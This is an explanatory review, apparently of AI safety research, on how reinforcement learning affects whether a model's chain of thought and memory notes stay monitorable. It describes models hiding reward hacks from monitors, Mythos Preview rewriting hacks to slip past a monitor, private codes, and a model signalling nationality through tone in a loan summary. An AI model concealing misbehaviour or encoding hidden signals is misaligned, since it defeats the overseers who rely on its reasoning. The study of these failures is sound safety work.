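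Shlegeris said he knew of no strong evidence against the linear assumption, but suggested the companies' own reinforcement learning teams probably know much more. In Google's small run, the share of unmentioned hacks more than tripled, which shows that pressure in an existing training run can have a large effect. But that result does not establish a threshold for a weaker grader in a larger run.

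In a test that involved no training, Anthropic measured how repeated feedback helps a model hide misbehaviour. It took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less noticeable. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When the model could see the monitor's explanations and make up to 50 edits over ten rounds, about 40% of the hacks were flagged too rarely to count as severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The result still suggests that a monitor that withstands one attempt to evade it can fail after many.

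### Remarks that could vanish unnoticed

Shlegeris gave an example in which every published measurement stays level while something important disappears. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking states a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the samples that exposed graders score, and the graders penalize it only then. The share of all samples that receive this penalty is

$$0.015\times0.001=0.000015=1.5\times10^{-5},$$

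or 15 in a million. Shlegeris wrote $1.5\times10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. The larger figure is correct for his other scenario, in which access to the reasoning changes 1% of the verdicts.

If the run contained ten trillion tokens and samples averaged 10,000 tokens each, there would be a billion samples, and the graders would have penalized the remark 15,000 times, not 150,000. The lower count makes the example less alarming but doesn't refute it. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner used only 146 examples to change how often GPT-4o-mini hacked, although they trained it by imitation, which teaches more per example.

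A penalty suppresses such a remark more weakly when the model rarely makes it. With the plain score-function estimator, a penalty of $c$ pushes down the remark's log-odds in proportion to $c\,m(1-m)$, where $m$ is how often the model makes it. The factor $m(1-m)$ is 0.25 for a remark in half of the samples and about 0.001 for one in 0.1% of them, so training would need a penalty about 250 times larger to push equally hard on the rarer remark.

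A grader might well penalize some remarks far more than others. It could, for example, deduct 0.01 points for reasoning that sounds unsure and 2.5 points for a stated wish to take control of a company's servers. OpenAI's dose experiments are therefore good evidence about the confidence of the reasoning but weaker evidence about alarming remarks. Shlegeris asked for similar experiments on properties closer to the ones that worried him.

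The monitorability score wouldn't reveal the loss either, because it comes from tests for other things, such as planted hints and rigged programs. A modest search of transcripts wouldn't be enough, because even if nothing had changed, a remark that the model makes in 0.1% of samples would be missing from a random set of 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. Shlegeris noted that OpenAI's staff, or models used to search for anomalies, might have read enough transcripts to notice such remarks before they disappeared. OpenAI told him that it thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share its reasons.

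The loss would harm some uses of monitoring more than others. If the model later tried to sabotage a system, its chain of thought would probably still describe the sabotage, because graders had only discouraged general statements about its goals, so a monitor could still catch the attempt. But the company would have lost an early sign that the model had such goals, and might go on to train other models on the model's text.

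### Pressure inherited from earlier models

The share of exposed episodes in one model's training doesn't account for what the model learned from its predecessors. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. These predecessors go back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also filtered some of the transcripts with tools that could read the chain of thought, which is a source of pressure separate from the reward code.

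Later models can therefore inherit an omission even after the company fixes the grader that caused it. Mowshowitz concludes that the exposure permanently reduces how much anyone can rely on the reasoning of Anthropic's future models. His claim is stronger than the evidence supports, since new training data or rewards could restore some openness, though fixing the grader alone wouldn't.

This also makes it hard to attribute a model's silence to any particular accident. Greenblatt suspects that indirect pressure at Anthropic had a larger effect than the accidents did. In November, OpenAI reported that training on model-generated data can increase controllability, which gives some support to concerns about inheritance. It did not measure how much of any model's concealment came from such training.

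### Testing a grader for exposure

The simplest check is to read exactly what the grader receives. Someone who knows that the chain of thought should be absent can spot the error immediately. One outside critic estimated that Anthropic could have found the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours by inspecting 100 random samples of the grader's input.

That depends on how common the error is. If a share $q$ of samples is exposed, the chance that $n$ random samples include at least one exposed sample is $1-(1-q)^n$.

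| Share of samples exposed | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

Inspecting a hundred samples would almost certainly have revealed the error if it affected 8% of them, but would probably have missed the exposure in Opus 4.8. Inspecting a few samples from every type of task works better, because it makes it easy to find an error that exposes all the reasoning in one small set of science problems, even if that set makes up only 0.01% of training. The critic guessed that several teams at Anthropic had built tasks independently and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A process to catch most such errors before training might take a couple of weeks to build.

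Reading the input shows whether the grader has access to the reasoning, but not whether it reacts. To test that, a developer can take a finished attempt, change the chain of thought from $z$ to $z'$, keep the answer and actions $y$ exactly as they were, and grade both versions:

$$\Delta=R(y,z')-R(y,z).$$

Suppose a model has completed a spreadsheet, and the developer inserts "I can't find the March sales, so I'll make up a figure" into its reasoning but leaves the spreadsheet unchanged. If the average score falls from 8 to 6, the grader is reading the reasoning and penalizing the admission. If the grader can't see the reasoning, the average should stay the same.

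A language model grader may give different scores to identical text, so the developer also has to grade the unchanged version repeatedly. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 400 gradings of each version. An automated system can run this test on random attempts from every task and flag differences larger than the grader's ordinary variation.

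Replacing the whole chain of thought with one from another attempt is a good general test of whether the grader has access to the reasoning, but it may miss a penalty that applies only to a few alarming statements. A developer can test for such a penalty by inserting those statements directly. If a model states a goal of gaining power in one sample out of 1,000, collecting 1,000 natural examples would take a million samples. Inserting the statement into 1,000 existing transcripts gives the same number immediately, and the developer can compare each one with its original.

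This test would help settle both disputes. Anthropic could run it on the graders for its computer-use, office and science tasks and publish how far their scores moved. OpenAI could check whether the grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking reacted to statements about power. Developers could also test the filters that select training transcripts by checking whether a change in the reasoning causes an accepted transcript to be rejected.

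A clear result would show how much pressure a grader applied, but not how much the model changed in response. To measure that change, a developer still needs a second run without the exposure, or a test of the finished model. A grader that passes can still change the reasoning through spillover.

Outsiders can't run any of these checks without the graders and transcripts. Shlegeris found OpenAI's account reasonable if he trusted the company on points it hadn't explained, but unconvincing if he assumed it had selected its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI had shown him a draft and answered his most important questions before publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR say they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They therefore couldn't independently check its estimates of exposure.

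## Can reasoning be rewarded for being informative?

A developer can reward a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. When Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training, their models hacked much less and their reasoning became more complete. In a follow-up, a separate training stage using this reward partly repaired models that had already learned to hide what they were doing. The main drawbacks were longer reasoning and, in some tests, fewer solved tasks. This method still rewards the reasoning itself, and in one experiment a model earned the reward with text that the monitor couldn't follow.

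### How much the reasoning tells a reader

Mutual information is how much knowing one thing helps in predicting another. Here it compares the probability of an output $y$ for someone who has read the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $z$ with its probability for someone who has read only the prompt:

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,z)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose that, for a given prompt, a coding model writes a general program half the time and a rigged one the other half. If the reasoning states which kind the model will write, and the model writes that kind 90% of the time, the logarithm is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, when the program matches the reasoning and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, when it doesn't. The average, which is the mutual information, is 0.37. If the reasoning always describes a general program, whichever kind the model writes, the mutual information is zero.

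The probability of an output without any reasoning is hard to compute, because it is an average over everything the model might have thought. Anwar and colleagues estimate it from the $K$ attempts that GRPO already samples for each prompt:

$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,z_k).$$

An attempt scores well if its output is more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the group as a whole. The researchers divide the score by the length of the output, scale it and cap it. This reward needs no answer key, unlike one based on the probability of the correct answer, so a wrong output that the reasoning predicts can score as well as a right one. If sixteen attempts at 17 × 24 all reach 408, each scores about zero, however clear its reasoning, because any of the sixteen chains of thought predicts 408.

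The reward also pays for information that a monitor may not need. If $B$ is the property the monitor looks for, such as whether the program is rigged, then

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(B;Z\mid X)+I(Y;Z\mid X,B).$$

The second term covers everything else about the output, such as whether the program uses a loop. Only the first term can help the monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I(B;Z\mid X)}$. In the coding example, this limit is 86 percentage points, and the actual gain is 40, from 50% to 90%. A real monitor may gain less because it can't interpret the text or misjudges what the text describes.

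### Three tasks with a flawed grader

Anwar and colleagues published their first study in February 2026 and revised it in October. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with an easy exploit:

- In MBPP, the model had to write a short program and could see two of its three tests. It earned the reward by passing those two, even if the program failed the third.
- In BigMath, the model answered hard mathematics problems, but the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The prompt hinted that negative answers earned more.
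- In Lean4, the model translated a mathematical statement into the proof-checking language Lean. It earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if the translation said only "True".

Another Qwen model served as the monitor and read the reasoning but not the output. The researchers compared four rewards. The first graded only the task, and the second also rewarded the model when the monitor judged its reasoning honest. The other two added to the second either the informativeness reward or a reward for monitor accuracy. The accuracy reward is given when the monitor's verdict is correct, so it requires knowing which attempts are hacks. For reference, the researchers also trained models with a correct grader.

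Each cell below gives monitor accuracy, hacking and honest success at the end of training, in percent.

| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92 / 96 / 3 | 32 / 99 / 1 | 16 / 85 / 14 |
| Task and monitor's verdict | 28 / 72 / 25 | 6 / 97 / 1 | 1 / 98 / 1 |
| Both, plus informativeness | 89 / 12 / 71 | 94 / 1 / 19 | 51 / 26 / 23 |
| Both, plus monitor accuracy | 94 / 5 / 79 | 94 / 1 / 26 | 81 / 6 / 32 |
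| Correct grader | 92 / 7 / 78 | 90 / 3 / 24 | 79 / 7 / 34 |

In BigMath and Lean4, the monitor missed most hacks even when no reward depended on the reasoning. The BigMath model wrote what looked like a sincere solution and then submitted a negative number. Judging from the accuracy figures, the monitor caught about a third of these hacks, and fewer than one in five in Lean4. When the researchers repeated the Lean4 experiment with Gemma, a Google model, monitor accuracy fell from 73% to 17% during training, while hacking rose from 6% to 83%. Rewarding the model for a favourable verdict made the monitor almost useless on both tasks.

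On MBPP, which looks like an exception, the monitor was right 92% of the time under the task reward alone, even though the reasoning contained almost no information about the program. A judge rated the reasoning's coverage at 0.8 out of 4. The monitor probably did well because its instructions were to treat the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of hacking, and nearly every attempt was a hack.

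The informativeness reward sharply reduced hacking on all three tasks. It also raised coverage to 2.6 in MBPP, 3.3 in BigMath and 2.5 in Lean4, and legibility stayed close to 4. The reward for monitor accuracy did at least as well on every measure in the table, but a developer can use it only where the hacks are already known.

The monitor's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. In BigMath, where 1% of attempts were hacks, a monitor that called every attempt honest would be right 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the real one. In Lean4, the corresponding figures are 74% and 51%. These results show that the models hacked less, but not that the monitor would catch the remaining hacks.

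The reward values for MBPP may explain why hacking fell. Passing the visible tests earns 1, a favourable verdict earns another 1, and informativeness adds up to 0.5. A concealed hack with uninformative reasoning earns about 2, while an honest solution that the reasoning predicts earns up to 2.5. The reward for monitor accuracy adds 1 for a correct verdict and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Every hack then earns 1, whether or not the monitor catches it, and an honest solution earns 3. Even a failed honest attempt earns 2, so it is unsurprising that this reward works about as well as a correct grader.

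Others have had mixed results with rewarding monitor accuracy. The follow-up cites an earlier study in which the gains were limited and inconsistent. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, rewards based on a monitor's verdicts generally improved monitorability, though two measures of monitorability could lead to different conclusions about the same task.

Models trained with the informativeness reward solved fewer problems honestly than models trained with a correct grader, by 5 percentage points in BigMath, 7 in MBPP and 11 in Lean4. Their chains of thought were 1.5 times as long in MBPP, 1.9 times in BigMath and 5.1 times in Lean4. The strength of the reward also needs careful tuning. When the researchers set the cap too high for a 3-billion-parameter model, its reasoning became very simple and many of its programs didn't even pass the visible tests.

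### A separate stage of repair

A developer may already have a model whose reasoning has deteriorated. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a further stage of training for such models, with no task reward, no labels and no monitor. They cap the informativeness reward within each group of attempts, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also limit how far the output may change for any given piece of reasoning:

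$$\max_\theta\;R_{\text{info}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\chi^2}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x,z)\big)\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $D_{\chi^2}$, the chi-squared divergence, measures the distance between two distributions. The limit is meant to discourage private codes. Suppose the original model usually writes a general program after "I'll use a loop". If training turned that phrase into a signal for a rigged program, the output after it would change, and that change would count against the limit $\epsilon$. The update for informativeness changes only the reasoning tokens, and the update for the limit changes only the output tokens.

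The hardest test started from an MBPP model that had trained against a monitor and now hacked in 86% of attempts, almost always undetected.

| | Before | Informativeness alone | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 86% | 11% | 27% |
| Honest success | 11% | 21% | 49% |
| Hacks that the monitor caught | 1% | 55% | 37% |
| Other attempts wrongly flagged | 3% | 20% | 4% |

With the limit, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to 17%. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks. Without the limit, hacking fell further, but mostly because the programs stopped working. About 69% failed even the visible tests.

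Reasoning can become more informative in two ways, which the researchers call revelation and replacement. In revelation, the model keeps hacking but says so in its reasoning. In replacement, it reasons differently and then behaves differently. To distinguish the two, the researchers gave the repaired model's reasoning to the original hacking model and let it write the program. It solved 48% of the problems, as many as the repaired model. So the original model could already turn honest reasoning into honest code, and the repair mainly made it reason that way more often. The higher share of hacks caught suggests some revelation as well.

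Another test used a customer-support model that Haskins and colleagues had designed. They trained it on synthetic documents that told it to conceal product defects, and then on documents describing a monitor that would read its reasoning. None of these documents showed concealed reasoning, yet the model learned to deny defects without mentioning them in its reasoning. The repair stage reduced denials from 56% to 25% of the cases with a defect, and raised the share of denials that the monitor caught from 40% to 93%. Denials disappeared when the limit on output changes was removed. That limit keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before the repair, so it preserves unwanted behaviour as well as useful skills.

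Compression, which trains a model to reason more briefly, did milder damage. It shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by about two-thirds and lowered the combined rating for coverage and legibility from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. On science questions like those used in training, the repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broad set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. Compression had cut accuracy on the competition problems from 78% to 59%, and the repair raised it to 64%.

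Much of this recovery may come from longer text. A 56% recovery implies a rating of about 3.66. A model compressed for half as long scored 3.62, and in a separate test it wrote 315 tokens, about as many as the repaired model's 311. The repaired model's advantage at equal length is therefore small. The repaired model scores only 3.47 in another table in the paper, apparently from a different round of judging.

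### Models that had not been damaged

Anwar and colleagues also applied the stage to models whose reasoning they had not deliberately degraded. They tested whether monitors could predict, from part of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's reasoning, whether its response to a harmful request would be safe. Both monitors improved on all three benchmarks, by between 3 and 11 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe responses and is 50% for guessing. A probe reading the network's internal vectors improved by 3 to 9 points. On one benchmark, the monitors improved although the rate of unsafe behaviour stayed about the same (22% before and 23% after), so safer behaviour can't be the only reason for the improvement.

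The evidence that the reasoning came to affect the answer more is weaker. The researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by at least 10 percentage points. After training, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought with at least one such passage rose from 42% to 45%, well within the margin of error. The average chain also grew from 71 sentences to 115, giving it more chances to contain such a passage.

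An earlier version of the first study tried to make a model's reasoning reveal whether it suspects that it is being tested, which its output doesn't show. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a penalty on output changes, set at three strengths. The share of responses whose reasoning mentioned a test rose from 12% to 28% with the strongest penalty but fell to 7% with the weakest. They couldn't establish whether the model had become more suspicious or more open about its suspicions.

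### Text that predicts without explaining

Since the reward depends on the reasoning, training can favour any text that raises the reward, even if it doesn't explain the answer. The simplest way to make an answer predictable is to write it down early. A chain of thought that opens with "the answer is −50" makes the output very easy to predict, but doesn't show why the model chose it.

Anwar and colleagues reply that this reward is hard to exploit by repetition, since restating an answer that every attempt reaches earns nothing. They also measured how often the chain of thought contained the complete answer. In MBPP, none contained the complete program. In BigMath, 76% contained the answer, but so did 84% with a correct grader, because a calculation normally ends with its result. In Lean4, the share rose from zero to 53%. The researchers interpret this as drafting, since the copied text typically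 began more than halfway through the reasoning and the model sometimes corrected it. When they deleted all the copied passages, monitor accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on any task.

That is reassuring for MBPP and BigMath. In Lean4, monitor accuracy started so low that it is weak evidence of what the deleted text contributed, so copying may still account for much of the increase in measured information there.

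The researchers also tried to provoke exploitation by telling GPT-OSS-120B about the reward. When the model was told that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of its chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the measured information rose by about a quarter. When it was told the formula and how to exploit it, the share was 26%. A judge found an explicit attempt to game the reward in only about 1% of responses, and the researchers conclude that current models seldom make such attempts. But training can reinforce copying whether or not the model states an intention to game the reward.

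A private code is a more serious possibility, because the model's own probabilities determine the reward. The researchers tested this with simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving them while making a monitor expect a wrong answer. Without the informativeness reward, the model left out steps and still got about 60% right. With it, five runs went three different ways:

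- In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved nearly every equation in readable steps.
- In three runs, it showed more of its work but included mistakes that it ignored in its final answer.
- In the remaining run, it wrote text that the monitor couldn't decode. The measured information was by far the highest of any run, though the model became much worse at the equations.

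The researchers acknowledge that the reward can prevent a model from leaving things out of its reasoning but doesn't discourage codes. The follow-up's limit on output changes discourages new codes, but it can't rule out a code that the model already understood before this stage or one that ordinary training taught it.

The equations experiment deliberately set the rewards against each other. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies rewards as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. In its example of conflict, a length penalty made a model abbreviate its notes on a series of coin flips until a reader could no longer tell what they meant. On this view, an informativeness reward should be fairly safe when a model can earn all its rewards by reasoning openly, and riskier when another reward encourages it to hide its reasoning.

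Another objection is that the reward covers only information about the output, which a developer can usually read anyway. The researchers answer that a monitor may find the same information easier to extract from the reasoning, which fits OpenAI's coding experiment. But the reward leaves out much of what people hope to learn from a chain of thought, such as a hidden motive that doesn't help predict the output. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* warns against using a little fine-tuning to "fix" monitorability, because monitorability tests cover only behaviours that researchers already know to look for. The repair stage doesn't need a list of these behaviours, but the researchers' evidence that it works comes from tests with the same limitation.

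### Tests that would settle it

The most direct test for a private code is to measure how much the reasoning also helps a different model, not involved in the training, predict the output. If it helps, the information is in a form that others can read, but if only the trained model benefits, that model is probably using a code. Anwar and colleagues suggest using another model's probabilities in the reward itself, though they expect this to be harder to optimize.

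To check for empty repetition, researchers could delete restated answers and drafts from the reasoning, then measure how much information remains and what share of hacks a monitor catches. They could also alter a step in the middle of the reasoning and check whether the output changes to match.

A developer also needs to know whether the repair lasts. The follow-up's repair stage included no task reward, so hacking brought the models no reward. Researchers could resume training with the flawed grader, or against a monitor, and measure how quickly concealment returns. The most demanding test would use a strong model that had learned during ordinary training to hide harmful behaviour that isn't obvious from its output. If a monitor that read the repaired reasoning caught more of that behaviour than one that read only the output, the reward would have recovered information that developers couldn't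 get from the output alone.

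## Rewards on memory notes and on messages between steps

Long tasks can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so agents (models that act over many steps) save notes and continue from them. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents to write these notes, rewarding a note when the steps that rely on it succeed. This has made agents much better at some long tasks, but few researchers have measured how the training changes the notes. In one Google DeepMind experiment, a model learned to convey a loan applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary that was supposed to omit it.

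### How a later success trains an earlier note

The idea is older than today's language models. *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015) used REINFORCE, the score-function estimator, to train a network to read and write a separate memory. The network solved only very simple algorithmic problems, and learning where to read and write seemed difficult. A modern agent starts from a language model that can already write a usable summary, so it has much less to learn in training.

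*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about documents too long for it to read in one go. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, and after each portion it writes a new note of up to 1,024 tokens to replace the old one. At the end it answers from the question and the last note alone.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each question, the training program samples 16 complete runs and subtracts their average reward to get each run's advantage, $A$. Every token of every note in a run gets the same advantage. Apart from some stabilizing terms, the gradient is

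$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[A\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m_k\mid q,m_{k-1},c_k)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q,m_K)\Big)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the question, $c_k$ is the $k$-th portion of the document, $m_k$ is the note written after it and $y$ is the answer. If the model drops an important fact but guesses the answer anyway, training reinforces the faulty note too.

The training documents had at most 60,000 tokens, enough for about 12 notes. On documents of 3.5 million tokens, which take about 700 notes, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 72% of questions correctly, compared with 81% at 7,000 tokens. Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure performed much worse as documents grew longer.

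*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research several questions at once, with the same text serving as its memory note and its chain of thought. At each turn, the model writes a block of text that records what it has learned and works out what to do next, then issues a search or an answer. On the next turn, it combines that block with the search results in a new block, and the program deletes the old material. The reward depends only on the final answers. When computing the update, the program hides from each token any text that was deleted before the model wrote that token.

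The researchers trained the model on pairs of questions and tested it on up to 16 at a time. The table compares it with an untrained model twice its size that kept its full history.

| Questions per task | MEM1: correct answers | MEM1: peak tokens | Larger model: correct answers | Larger model: peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 640 | 0.73 | 1,560 |
| 8 | 1.87 | 801 | 1.55 | 4,470 |
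| 16 | 1.97 | 1,040 | 0.57 | 3,840 |

MEM1's advantage at 16 questions is large, but it still got only about one answer in eight right. The limit of 20 turns probably explains part of the low accuracy, since many of the questions need two searches.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) stores facts from long conversations as separate entries instead of one running note. For each new piece of information, a model called the memory manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing. Suppose a user who has adopted a dog named Buddy later mentions adopting another, Scout. An untrained manager may treat this as a contradiction and overwrite the entry about Buddy, whereas a trained one updates it to include both dogs.

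In one version of the training, the manager tries several operations on the same memory store, and a frozen model answers a question from each result. The manager earns a reward for each answer that exactly matches the reference answer. Comparing these rewards gives credit to a single write, while MemAgent gives it to a whole run.

With only 152 training questions, a Llama model trained this way scored 62.7% on a test of long conversations, compared with 45.7% for an existing memory system called Mem0. However, a version that imitated GPT-5's memory operations scored 58.8%, and with a Qwen model, training with rewards scored 61.5% and imitation scored 61.1%. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that Memory-R1 also trains the model that reads the store, so its scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from better notes and how much from better reading. Hy-Memory trains only the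 model that writes the notes.

Other recent methods try to assign credit more precisely. If a run lost the dogs' names in its third session, a note it writes in the tenth may look worse than the same note in a run that kept them. *Memory-R2* (2026) addresses this problem by rerunning part of the task from a shared memory state, according to *Learning What to Remember* (2026). *All-in-One Memory* (2026) uses a reward model to score the quality of each memory action directly, so a grader now reads the notes.

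Commercial developers also reward notes. During training, Cursor has its coding model Composer summarize its own work, then applies the final reward to every token the model produced, including the summaries.

### A summary that carried nationality in its tone

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied how such a reward can affect a message between two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized a fictional loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision (accept if Welsh, reject if English), while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor read the summary and deducted up to 1 from the reward for references to nationality.

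With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reward averaged well above 0.4, and it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers switched the nationality but left the rest of the application and the correct decision unchanged, the reward fell sharply, so nationality was affecting the model's decisions. The second step could not see the application, so the information must have passed through the summary.

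The tone of the model's summaries varied with the applicant's nationality. One Welsh applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the model wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was "very low". When the researchers changed her nationality to English, it wrote that she had "very little disposable income". In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the study, Farquhar says that even a person reviewing the summaries would find this difference hard to detect without comparing them side by side. The model in Arditi and colleagues' loan study also adjusted its financial reasoning to fit nationality, but it could still see the application when it decided.

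The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that references to nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, which left few explicit mentions to reinforce. So the loan task is good evidence that rewarding later success can give a summary a hidden function, but weak evidence that penalizing the summary makes a model hide information.

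Was the tone a private code, or would it have swayed any reader? To find out, the researchers gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and calculated

$$\text{learned decision advantage}=\frac{R_{\text{trained}}-R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{trained}}},$$

where the two rewards are those earned by the trained model's decisions and the frozen model's decisions. If the trained model averages 0.8 and the frozen one 0.4, the result is 50%.

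Early in ordinary training the advantage was low, so the tone influenced the frozen model almost as much as the trained one. The advantage later rose to about 50%. The researchers conclude that the two steps had begun to coordinate: the model wrote summaries that its own second step could decode better, which made them somewhat less useful to the frozen model. The 50% figure alone doesn't prove this, because a model whose summaries hid nothing reached a similar figure by learning to make better decisions.

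### Cutting the later reward

Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is to stop later rewards from training earlier steps. Let $m$ be the summary, $R_{\text{note}}$ its own reward and $R_{\text{out}}$ the reward for the decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the model with

$$(R_{\text{note}}+R_{\text{out}})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(m\mid x)+R_{\text{out}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m).$$

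MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes $R_{\text{out}}$ from the first term. The model still learns to make good decisions from a summary, but it is not rewarded for writing a summary that leads to a rewarded decision. To encourage planning, $R_{\text{note}}$ can include approval from an overseer, who judges how useful the step will be without observing what happens next. MONA removes all of the later reward, whereas the reward targeting that Drori and colleagues used on chains of thought removes only a penalty.

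On the loan task, the MONA model's reward averaged about 0.4 and did not change when the nationality was switched. The model did not get the extra reward available from using nationality, the behaviour the researchers wanted to prevent.

A model that earns less reward in training can still do better work. In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned a reward when the program passed those tests. A grader also scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to repeat one trivial test. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on independent tests.

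MONA's main drawback is that a model can miss something useful that it would have learned from later success but that its overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. In a small grid-based game, they also found that noisier approval made the fully myopic agent less reliable, and that an agent then needed rewards from further ahead to perform well. They do not recommend MONA for current systems.

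If an overseer rewards each memory note when it is written, the model could lose a lot of useful information, because a note's value often becomes clear only later. In one of its failures, MemAgent was asked for the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. In portion 143 of the document, the model read that Brian Doyle-Murray was Bill Murray's older brother, but it didn't save this. In portion 215, it learned that Doyle-Murray was the guest star. An overseer who had read only the first 143 portions might also have considered the fact irrelevant, whereas a reward for the final answer can teach a model to save such facts.

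An overseer could make better judgements by looking at what happens next, but this can bring back hidden signals. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how well a frozen model decided after reading the summary, the summary writer again learned to signal nationality through tone. Basing approval on a forecast could have the same flaw, because a forecaster that noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward. How far approval can depend on outcomes remains an open problem, which *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) also discusses.

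### Do trained notes stay readable and complete?

Few direct measurements exist, and most concern accuracy or usefulness, not readability. *ViStep-RL* (2026) reports one of the few human evaluations. Three annotators, who did not know which model had produced each record, rated records of 200 tasks done by agents that work with images. They judged "provenance validity" (roughly, whether the evidence had a valid source) and "downstream support" (whether it supported what followed).

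| Training | Provenance validity | Downstream support |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.5% | 45.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| ViStep-RL | 68.0% | 55.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning did not noticeably damage either property in this test. But the test used 200 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The annotators also rated the agent's whole record, not just its notes.

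*CompactionRL* (2026) trains an agent to write summaries when its working text gets too long, and includes instructions for a model that judges them. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on how accurately it preserves requirements, failures and next steps, and on how useful it is for continuing the task. It counts later mistakes against the summary only if the summary caused them. Under these instructions, the judge favours dense information and does not score how easy the summary is for a person to follow.

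Training may also make a summary more internally consistent. In an example from *AutoCompact* (2026), a coding model trained by imitation noted an unresolved syntax error but proposed to finish anyway. After reinforcement learning, the model recorded that its changes were complete and proposed to check them before submitting. The researchers chose this single comparison as an illustration.

The notes that Yu and colleagues print from MemAgent are in plain English, but one set contains a serious error. The question asked for the headquarters of a company where a singer had once worked. By the time the model read that Tata Consultancy Services was based in Mumbai, its note was nearly full of irrelevant companies. It added Tata at the end, where the length limit cut off the entry before the location. In a later note, the model confused Tata with another company and wrote that Tata was based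 in Faridabad, which it repeated until the end. A reader without the original document could not tell from the notes that this location was wrong.

Reading a note may not reveal its effect on later behaviour either. *The Memory Trap* (2026) studied notes that models wrote after harmless interactions, without training on the notes. After a user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to prioritize speed, its notes raised the rate of unsafe actions in later tasks from under 1% to between 51% and 72%. In a related test, notes that seemed narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes that seemed broad.

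Completeness is hard to measure automatically. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) describes a ten-session pilot on whether a model keeps expressions of doubt when it condenses its notes. An automatic scorer counted an expression of doubt as lost when the model changed "(unconfirmed)" to "pending confirmation", although the meaning was the same. The researchers treated the pilot as unresolved.

### What the evidence on chains of thought suggests

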